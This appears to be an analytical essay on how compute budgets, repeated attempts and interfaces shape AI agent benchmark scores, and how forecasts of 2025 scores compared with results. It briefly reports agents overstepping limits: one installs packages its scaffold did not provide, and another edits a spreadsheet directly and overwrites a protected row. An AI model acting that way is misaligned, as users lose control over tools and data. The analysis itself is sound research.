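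OSWorld's scoring accounts for some of the missing gain, because its scripts recognize only one solution per task. In 35 tasks, the judge seemed to have picked a wrong attempt by GPT-5 when at least one correct attempt was available. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed these tasks by hand and found the chosen attempt acceptable in about two thirds of them. Counting those attempts as correct raises GPT-5's score with ten attempts from 69.9% to 76.3%. The researchers rechecked only apparent failures, so their correction could not have lowered the score.

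Mixing models also helped. With five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, the score was 72.6%, slightly above the 72.4% that students achieved in the original OSWorld study.

With the same total number of steps, several attempts did better than one if each had enough steps. Four attempts sharing 200 steps scored 4.25 points more than one attempt with all 200, and ten sharing 1,000 scored 6.4 points more than one with all 1,000. With smaller budgets, a single attempt did better, much as McFadyen and colleagues found for coding. Agent S3 called its model only about 35 times per task, so a single attempt would seldom have used all 200 steps.

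The gains in *MolmoWeb* look even larger. On WebVoyager, its 8-billion-parameter agent scored 78.2% in one attempt of up to 100 steps and 86.2% in three attempts of up to 30 steps each. However, the judge that scores the benchmark also selected the best attempt, so the higher figure is pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

On Online-Mind2Web, giving an agent four attempts of up to 100 steps raised its score from 35.3% to 60.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved about 82%, so the agent probably had almost no chance of solving many of them.

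*MolmoWeb* also shows why some variety between attempts is useful. An agent that always took its most likely action scored 61.4% on WebVoyager, compared with 68.5% for one that chose partly at random. The first agent sometimes got stuck repeating clicks or scrolls that had already failed.

### The same software tasks through a screen

Computer use and coding usually differ in both the task and the interface. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) isolated the effect of the interface by giving the same agents the same software tasks through different interfaces. The tasks include fixing SWE-bench issues, rebuilding a web page from a picture, and changing a code editor's settings.

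Agents that worked only through the screen, mouse and keyboard solved an average of 22.9% of the software tasks. When they could also edit files and run commands directly, they solved 50.7%, often coming close to agents built specially for software work.

In an earlier version of the study, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) describe agents that typed into a search bar instead of the open file, indented code incorrectly and overlooked the wavy lines that mark errors. Agents also often repeated an action that had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed none of the tasks that required renaming something throughout a project, but it completed half of them once the researchers told it to use the editor's renaming tool, an improvement that extra steps might not have produced.

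The study doesn't compare different budgets, and a tight budget may have widened the gap. In the 2025 version, agents had at most 20 steps. An agent that works through the screen may need several steps to open a file, place the cursor and type a correction, while an agent with direct tools can replace the text in one step.

Direct tools can also reduce the compute an agent needs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built Agent S3 from an older agent, Agent S2, by removing a layer of planning and letting the agent write and run code when that seemed easier than clicking. When both agents used GPT-5, Agent S3 scored 62.6% on OSWorld, compared with 48.8% for Agent S2, and made half as many model calls per task. This 13.8-point gain was almost twice the gain from making ten attempts.

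### How much of OSWorld is computer use?

OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so an agent can complete tasks by clicking through programs or by running commands. Epoch AI inspected all 361 tasks in common use and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In one of these, the agent must force a frozen program to quit from the command line. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet without using the spreadsheet program.

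A higher OSWorld score can reflect better coding. Agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the public leaderboard than agents that only use the screen. Some agents install such tools themselves. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download two Python packages to build a table of contacts, although its scaffold included no tool for running code.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the scoring script also requires a pickup time of noon. Many other instructions are ambiguous. Someone who asks to align a text box to the right may want to move the box or only the text inside it. Longer reasoning may help an agent guess what the user meant, but this skill has little to do with operating a computer.

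The benchmark also changes over time. The July 2025 revision that produced OSWorld-Verified changed most of the instructions and scoring scripts, and its maintainers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, so they can become easier, harder or impossible without anyone editing them.

Scores from before and after the revision are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues report results on both versions for several agents. Their own agent with o3 scored 45.2% on the original and 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a gain of 7.9 points without more steps or a better model. UI-TARS-1.5's score fell slightly, from 42.5% to 41.8%. A change of nearly eight points can easily hide the effect of a larger budget, since doubling the step limit added only about two points.

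### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

Computer-use scores have risen quickly since the revision. *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and Claude Fable 5 reportedly reached 86% by August 2026. If agents can't pass the roughly 10% of tasks that contain serious errors, the highest possible score is about 90%, so extra compute can now raise scores only a little.

One of the largest jumps between successive models was from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, whose reported scores on OSWorld-Verified rose 27.7 points, from 47.3% to 75.0%. Their reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose only 2.1 points, from 55.6% to 57.7%.

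GPT-5.4 improved more on OSWorld-Verified than on SWE-Bench Pro, even as a share of the points GPT-5.2 had left to gain. If agents can't solve the 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI considers broken, GPT-5.2 had about 14 points left on that benchmark, and GPT-5.4 gained 15% of them. On OSWorld-Verified, with a ceiling of 90%, GPT-5.2 had about 43 points left, and GPT-5.4 gained 65% of them.

Larger inference budgets are unlikely to account for most of the computer-use gain. In experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, giving GPT-5 ten attempts instead of one added 7.3 points. Even if every further tenfold increase in compute added as much, a gain of 27.7 points would take about 6,000 times the compute. Doubling the step limit or comparing eight proposals for each action would add even less.

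Training and the interface are more likely explanations. The older GPT-5 had already scored 63.4% on OSWorld-Verified with a separate clicking model and several proposals per step, well above GPT-5.2's score. This suggests OpenAI's models could plan many of the tasks before they could carry them out on their own. If so, training a model to read screens and click accurately would raise its score sharply without making it much better at coding. The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from training and how much from changes to the scaffold.

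### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* leaves much more room for improvement. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails change what it should submit. Each task has about 27 checks, and Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the result passes all of them. A partial score gives credit for each check passed.

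The models in the table below used their highest reasoning settings and could take several actions at once.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | 161 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | 103 | $72.40 |

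*OSWorld 2.0* interprets these results as showing that the number of output tokens needed for each extra point rises steeply. GPT-5.5 completes 13% or 14% of the tasks with a few thousand output tokens per point, while each further point from the Claude models takes 25,000 to 30,000. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show how any one model's score changes with more tokens. The differences in score are also small. Opus 4.8 completed only two or three more tasks than Opus 4.7.

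Changing the interface had an effect of similar size. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it could take only one action at a time and 18.2% when it could take several, using the same number of output tokens.

The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned, from low to xhigh for GPT-5.5 and up to max for the two Opus models. No model scored much above 20% at any setting, although the leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld. Longer reasoning may make some tasks harder. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen, so its close button has moved by the time the agent decides where to click. Only six tasks have a screen that changes in this way.

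Success also falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, agents did well on just 11%, because many of these require precise timing or a careful look at an image.

Agents' main problems are now forgetting instructions, missing messages that arrive while they are working, and guessing when they should ask the user, rather than clicking. GPT-5.5 avoided much of the clicking by spending 78% of its budget on code, file edits and similar methods, which saved tokens but sometimes damaged the result. In a purchasing task, for example, it edited the data inside a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

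Agents could in principle catch such mistakes with more reasoning or more steps, but they used less than 7% of their budgets to recover from errors and repair them. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that better checking and repair would help more than a larger budget, although it doesn't test an agent trained to do this. Shen and colleagues came closer to testing this by training an agent with a gradually increasing step limit, so that it learned when to explore and when to go back. The trained agent improved on the untrained version by 8% on WebArena and 9% on WebVoyager.

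## How did this reasoning fare in forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores?

When AI Digest surveyed forecasters at the end of 2024, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was too high for coding and too low for computer use and hacking. Some respondents expected very high coding scores because they thought, reasonably, that the tasks suited reasoning models. The size of the coding and computer-use errors depends on which scores one counts as the start and end of the year.

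### The survey and its results

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, so later respondents had seen much stronger evidence about reasoning models than earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

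The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The group's forecasts were too high on only one of the five benchmarks, though such a group might be expected to overestimate scores on all of them.

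| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |

The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the actual score because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions, and few respondents can have been that close themselves. The median before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. The change also shows how strongly one result from a reasoning model affected expectations. OpenAI's figure of about 24% for o3 came from its own test, while the 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best measurement of o3 was only 18.7%.

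The results for RE-Bench and Cybench cover slightly fewer tasks than the questions did. Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13 on RE-Bench is an average over five of the seven tasks. On Cybench, Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39.

### The reasons respondents gave

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified, some argued that the tasks were particularly suited to reasoning models. Others pointed out that AI companies worked especially hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and that Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model. A few noted that the best score was already 72% and argued that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb.

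People who forecast low scores on OSWorld thought the tasks needed multimodal skills that language models lacked, such as combining text with images. People who forecast high scores saw the obstacles as engineering problems that more work would solve. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the worry about multimodal skills was overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without using the screen, but adds that few people probably knew this at the time.

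Neither Epoch AI nor Binksmith and colleagues report a rationale that compares coding with computer use, so there is no direct evidence that anyone in the survey expected inference-time compute to help coding more and set both forecasts accordingly. The rationales for SWE-bench and OSWorld can be combined into that argument, but they may have come from different people. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated. People who expected rapid progress on one benchmark therefore tended to expect it on others, which suggests that general optimism about AI influenced many forecasts.

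Respondents also applied the argument about reasoning models to RE-Bench. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to say that its tasks suited such models and gave fast feedback. They were closer to the result than those who forecast less than 0.9, who mostly gave no substantial reasons. However, a few forecasts were above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible average score.

On Cybench, the same argument would have improved the forecast. Agents there get feedback from every command, and a program can check their answers, so extra compute should help. But the low forecasts that Epoch AI describes were made for other reasons. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

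### Comparing the gains in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains on these benchmarks because the starting scores were so different. A rise from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth of a model's failures, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top and bottom of the scale.

The odds are the number of successes per failure. A model that solves 80% of its tasks has four successes for every failure, so its odds are 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of this number:

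$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds. A rise of 1 in log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

On SWE-bench Verified, the starting score was 55%, or odds of 1.22. The median forecast was 88%, or odds of 7.33, which is six times the starting odds, so the forecast gain was $\ln 6 = 1.79$. The actual score was 80.9%, or odds of 4.24, which is about 3.5 times the starting odds, so the actual gain was 1.24.

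| Benchmark | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds | Actual gain as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.79 | 1.24 | 69% |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 | 137% |
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 | 193% |
| FrontierMath | 3.49 | 3.52 | 101% |

RE-Bench isn't in the table because its scores aren't percentages. The large figure for FrontierMath is mostly due to its very low starting score. If the best model had started at 1% instead of 2%, the gain would have been 0.7 higher. More than three quarters of the gain came before 2025, from o3's reported score of 24%.

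On this scale, the median forecasts predicted a larger gain for coding than for computer use, but computer use gained more. The predicted order depends on the scale, because in percentage points respondents expected OSWorld to gain slightly more than SWE-bench Verified (35.5 points against 33).

An outdated starting score made the Cybench forecast less accurate. The organizers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. If respondents had started from 45% and forecast the same gain of 1.11 in log-odds, their median would have been 71% instead of 62%, removing almost half of the 20-point error.

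The comparison between coding and computer use is less certain than it appears in the table, because it assumes that a model could score 100% on both benchmarks. If no model can solve the 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in which OpenAI found serious faults, or the roughly 10% of OSWorld tasks that Epoch AI considers invalid, the highest possible scores are 83.6% and about 90%. Replacing the failures in the formula with the distance to these maximums gives a gain of 2.75 for SWE-bench Verified and 2.41 for OSWorld, which reverses their order.

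These ceilings are too low, because later models passed both. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed an agent at 90.2% on OSWorld by August 2026. But some of the higher coding scores probably come from memorized solutions, so the ceiling for a model that had never seen the tasks is hard to know. With a ceiling of 95%, the gain on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.43, well below OSWorld's.

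### Where SWE-bench Verified started

The coding forecast looks worse if o3's reported 71.7% is the starting score. From that score, the median forecast implied a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 0.51, or 48% of the forecast gain.

Starting from o3's score also changes what the forecasts imply about task types. The expected gain is then 1.06, well below the 1.53 expected for OSWorld, so anyone who accepted that score and agreed with both median forecasts was predicting faster progress in computer use than in coding.

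Binksmith and colleagues rejected the 71.7% score because it was a best-of-five result, but many forecasters used it anyway. Epoch AI lists it beside the official starting score, and some respondents took 72% to be the best score so far. Others started from 55%, the score of Amazon's Q Developer Agent, probably because the organizers didn't update the reference scores until several weeks after they opened the survey.

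If 71.7% was a best-of-five score, comparing it with a single-attempt score a year later understates progress. Binksmith and colleagues report that the best score they accepted rose from 55% to 62% during December 2024. Starting from 62%, the median forecast implied a gain of 1.50, and the actual gain was 0.95, or 63% of the forecast. Whichever of these starting scores is used, progress on coding was between about half and two thirds of what was expected.

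The survey's strict rule for SWE-bench Verified had little effect on the final score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82.0% by September 2025 with several attempts and no access to the hidden tests. Counting that score would raise the gain from 55% to 1.32, still well below the forecast.

### How OSWorld reached 72.6%

Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its review. The new figure matches the best score that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues achieved by selecting among ten attempts, five by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5. The official result for computer use therefore relies on parallel scaling, unlike the one for coding.

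Users of the prediction market Manifold argued about whether such a score should count. The survey's rules, set out in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, allow scaffolds and other ways of using inference-time compute. They exclude pass@k because the students who set the human score had one try at each task and couldn't see how the scoring worked. One trader correctly argued that selecting among ten attempts isn't pass@k, since nothing checks the attempts against the correct result. The judge model never sees the benchmark's scoring script. But the trader wrongly thought that the attempts shared a plan and split up midway, when they were ten separate runs.

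A harder rule to satisfy is that the system may not spend more on compute than a person would earn for the same task. Students took a median of about two minutes per task, which at $30 an hour comes to one dollar. Agent S3 with GPT-5 calls its model about 35 times per attempt, so ten attempts take around 350 calls, not counting those that describe and compare the attempts. To stay within one dollar, each call would have to cost less than a third of a cent. That seems very low for a model that reads screenshots, so the system may have broken the rule when it scored 72.6%.

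The benchmark had also changed. When OSWorld's maintainers stopped reporting scores on the original version, Eli Lifland, who decided the survey's results, wrote on Manifold that the question should resolve using his best estimate of the score on the original. The 72.6% appears to be a score on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) lists a 70% score on that version by the same agent, using ten attempts by GPT-5.

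No single correction converts scores between the original and revised versions of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% on the original to about 36% on the revised version, while OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31% with the same limit of 100 steps. The GTA1 agent with o3 gained 7.9 points. The last row below is GPT-5's single-attempt score minus those 7.9 points, as a cautious estimate for the original benchmark.

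| Score counted as the OSWorld result | Score | Gain in log-odds from 24.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts with selection | 72.6% | 2.10 |
| Epoch AI's first figure | 66.3% | 1.80 |
| One attempt by GPT-5 | 62.6% | 1.64 |
| One attempt by GPT-5, adjusted for the revision | 54.7% | 1.31 |

The median respondent forecast a gain of 1.53 for computer use, which was too low in the first three cases and too high in the last. OSWorld gained more than SWE-bench Verified's 1.24 in all four cases, although the last margin is too small to mean much. Extra attempts explain part of the unexpected gain in computer use, but the score on the revised benchmark was above the forecast even without them.

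### AI 2027's forecasts for the middle of the year

The AI Futures Project made similar forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI might take over coding and then surpass humans in general in 2027. The project forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025.

Coding scores again rose less than forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. The starting score was 72%, and the best score by the middle of the year was Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. The gain in log-odds was 0.13, compared with a forecast of 0.79.

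That comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the 72% seems to be o3's disputed score. A reader commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* points out that the best score on the public leaderboard when the scenario appeared was 65.4%. The gain from 65.4% to 74.5% is 0.44, more than three times the gain from 72%, but still well below the 1.10 needed to reach 85%.

The choice of final score matters just as much. *Checking in on AI-2027* counts scores that use parallel attempts, which put Opus 4.1 at about 80% in August and Sonnet 4.5 at 82% in late September. It concludes that the forecast was nearly right and only about a month late. The same reader objects that nobody knows how many attempts Anthropic made or what they cost, so they might cost more than a human engineer. The reader also argues that if parallel attempts count at the end, they should count at the start, when Claude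 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 70.3% with them. Going from 70.3% to 82.0% is a gain of 0.65, compared with the 0.87 needed to reach 85%.

Computer-use scores came closer to the scenario. *AI 2027* projected a rise from 38%, the score of OpenAI's Operator, to 65%, a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. According to a trader on Manifold, the CoAct-1 agent reported 60.8% in early August, a gain of 0.93. Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% at the end of September, and Agent S3 reached about 70% on 3 October with ten attempts. If some of these scores come from the revised benchmark, the true gain may be smaller.

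The AI Futures Project found that METR's time horizon for software tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, among those that led to the same date for AI coders that outperform humans. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. By the first comparison, models were learning to do longer software tasks about as fast as expected, while their SWE-bench Verified scores lagged. This suggests that the benchmark itself contributed to the shortfall, not only the pace of AI progress in coding.

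### Ajeya Cotra's scorecard and the Metaculus forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, finished third in the AI Digest survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, so she didn't know about o3's high scores. Reviewing her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated progress on nearly all the benchmarks except FrontierMath, so her error wasn't specific to coding.

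For her 2026 predictions, Cotra thinks the exact inference budget seldom matters, because AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. In unclear cases, she assumes a budget similar to a person's pay for the same work. That may be reasonable for tasks such as organizing a birthday party, but the budget can greatly affect a benchmark score, as the ten attempts on OSWorld show.

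Her next forecasts for software were too low. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

Some of AI Digest's respondents overestimated coding progress more than others. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project finished tenth of 413, but he did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench Verified, because he expected too much progress. His colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench for the same reason. As a group, they did well on Cybench, where most respondents expected too little progress.

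Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, answered the same benchmark questions. Only eight to 15 people answered each one, so their forecasts are weak evidence. At one point during 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.8% for OSWorld, 70.3% for Cybench, 65.7% for FrontierMath and 1.25 for RE-Bench. These forecasts were closer to the results than the AI Digest medians for OSWorld and Cybench, but further off for SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and RE-Bench. By June, the median on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had risen to 72.3%, almost exactly the official result. Seeing scores rise during the year probably helped these forecasters on OSWorld, but they still overestimated coding scores.

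### A forecast without inference-time compute

A statistical forecast from February 2025 shows how much of the expected rise in coding scores could be predicted without an argument about reasoning models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores from models' release dates. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method left out the recent growth in inference-time compute.

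They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The line predicts the best model's rating at a future date. They then converted ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, on which the log-odds of success rise linearly with the rating. They tested this approach on 38 older models, predicting the newer ones from the earlier ones. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points.

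The researchers made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best scaffolds on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. They expected scores of 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best by January 2026. The table uses the higher forecast where there are two.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Result |
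|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical forecast for SWE-bench Verified is within a percentage point of the survey's median. Someone could therefore have forecast close to 88% by extending the trend, without believing that coding was especially suited to reasoning models. This makes it hard to attribute the median respondent's error to that belief.

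The warning that the forecasts might be too low was right for two of the three benchmarks. Scores were 16 points above the forecast on Cybench and 0.40 above it on RE-Bench, but six points below it on SWE-bench Verified. All three benchmarks consist of technical tasks in which an agent can run its work and see the results, so if extra inference-time compute had been the main factor missing from the forecasting model, all three scores should have been above the forecasts.

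Two features of the method may explain part of this pattern. The best public scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified already used more inference-time compute than the simple one, so the 87% forecast included some of the effect of that extra compute. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's scores, from agents that METR hadn't put much effort into improving. They therefore made no forecast with better scaffolds, and the 0.73 forecast was probably too low from the start. They were also very uncertain about RE-Bench. Their 95% interval for when agents would reach a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which includes the actual date.

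### Were the arguments for fast coding progress wrong?

Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the arguments for fast progress on SWE-bench Verified were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't end closer to 90%. The reviewer suggests that the remaining failures might show a real weakness in the models, or that the shortfall might be chance, and thinks a seven-point error shouldn't do much to change the views of forecasters as a group.

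The argument that scores rise quickly once they start to climb was weaker than the others. An S-shaped curve is steepest at 50%, where a gain of 0.1 in log-odds adds about 2.5 percentage points. The same gain adds 2.0 points at 72%, where some respondents started, and only 1.1 at 88%. On this curve, progress was already slowing where these respondents started.

Faulty tasks may also explain more of the shortfall than the reviewer thought. The review relied on the estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty, which is too few to keep scores near 80%, but OpenAI's later audit found that 16.4% were. Epoch AI's own runs also suggest that faulty tasks played a larger part. Of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 87% had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested, so even picking the best attempt at each problem would have scored a point below the median forecast.

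This result doesn't refute the claim that coding tasks suit reasoning models, because that claim alone doesn't imply a score of 88%. Reaching 88% also required companies to increase inference-time compute enough and the benchmark to have enough solvable tasks left. The low OSWorld forecasts have a similar weakness. Poor multimodal skills were a problem at the end of 2024, but companies could improve them within a year, and agents could often avoid the problem by writing code.

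Respondents' ranges held up better than their single best guesses. Respondents could add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of these intervals contained the result for SWE-bench Verified and for RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. These figures are close to 80%, so respondents were fairly realistic about their uncertainty. However, the 127 to 149 intervals per question are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were all forecasts of the same outcome, and one surprising score could have made most of them miss. The OSWorld figure may be based on the earlier result of 66.3%, which still appears in part of the review.

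Five benchmarks in one year can't isolate the effect of inference-time compute. Over the same period, companies released better-trained models, developers built better scaffolds, and agents used larger budgets. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, which Epoch AI suggests may reflect a general capability that differs between models. Only SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are directly relevant to the comparison between coding and computer use, and the official SWE-bench Verified result comes from a single attempt, while the OSWorld result was chosen from ten.

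## How does the compute budget of a test change the trend a forecaster sees?

A fixed token budget can make progress look slower than it is. Long tasks take more tokens than short ones, so the budget stops agents on the longest tasks first. As models become able to complete longer tasks, they reach the limit more often. Forecasters who extend the trend in time horizons will then underestimate what models can do with more tokens, and the error grows with each year they project.

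Suppose an agent needs 1.5 million tokens for every hour a task would take a person. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, no agent can finish a task that would take a person more than 100 minutes. A model capable of five-hour tasks and a successor capable of 50-hour tasks would get the same time horizon, and a forecaster would see no progress between them. The forecaster couldn't tell the cause from the score, because running out of tokens halfway through and finishing with the wrong answer both count as failures.

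### Time horizons for hacking

AISI measured the effect of the token budget on its capture-the-flag tasks. It counted a run as a failure if the agent hadn't succeeded within the budget, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it was roughly 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one.

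The larger budget also made progress look faster. In earlier work with 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had found that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that means 60% more doublings in the same period, horizons double every 2.9 months with the larger budget. Over a year, they would grow by a factor of

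$$2^{12/4.7}\approx 5.9$$

with the smaller budget and

$$2^{1.6\times 12/4.7}\approx 17$$

with the larger one.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best 80% time horizon now | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Growth in a year | 5.9 times | 17 times |
| Projected horizon after a year | 12 hours | 240 hours |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven now and 20 after a year, when they are 12 hours (a long working day) and 240 hours (six working weeks). A forecaster who saw only the results with the smaller budget would expect the best models to reach 14 hours in about 13 months, although they already do so with 50 million tokens.

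These projections are rough. The 4.7-month doubling time is based on a longer period than the 60% comparison, and either trend could change within a year. A horizon of 240 hours is also far beyond what current tests can measure well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's software tasks.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since the latest models AISI tested scored higher with more than 100 million. Progress is also less even than the trend suggests. On roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

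The choice of tasks can also change a trend. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this expansion reduced the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Growth over a year therefore rises from 4.6 times to 6.9 times, a smaller change than AISI's larger budget made. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which should limit the budget's effect on METR's trend.

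### How many tokens a longer task needs

AISI's comparison of human time with the fewest tokens an agent needed covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relation is roughly a power law,

$$T = c\,h^{\alpha},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ the human time and $c$ a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs between $10^{0.7}\approx 5$ and $10^{1}=10$ times as many tokens.

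No model completed the 20-hour network attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A similar task ten times as long would take a person 200 hours, and by this rule an agent would need at least 150 to 300 million tokens. If an agent failed that task with a budget of 50 million, we would learn almost nothing about its ability.

AISI's rounded figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, suggest that long tasks may need even more tokens. With an exponent of 1.0, if a one-minute task needs 9,000 tokens, a one-hour task needs 540,000. Going from thousands to millions requires an exponent of at least 1.1, which means a task ten times as long needs at least 13 times as many tokens. The rounded figures may describe typical runs rather than those that used the fewest tokens, but AISI doesn't explain the difference.

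With 20 times as many tokens, the agents' horizons in AISI's results grew only six- or sevenfold. If the budget were the only limit, the agents would have completed tasks 20 to 70 times as long, according to the power law. They must often have failed for other reasons, such as missing skills or uncorrected mistakes.

The relation is also uncertain for the longest tasks. It includes only tasks that some agent solved, and the long tasks that agents can solve may need unusually little compute. METR also measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

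### Rebuilding whole programs

Some abilities appear only with compute budgets far larger than usual. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and launched in June 2026, agents must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. Each new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run after 4% of its spending, and the benchmark would have recorded a failure.

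An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Even the limits on Epoch AI's own leaderboard, ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, would have stopped it.

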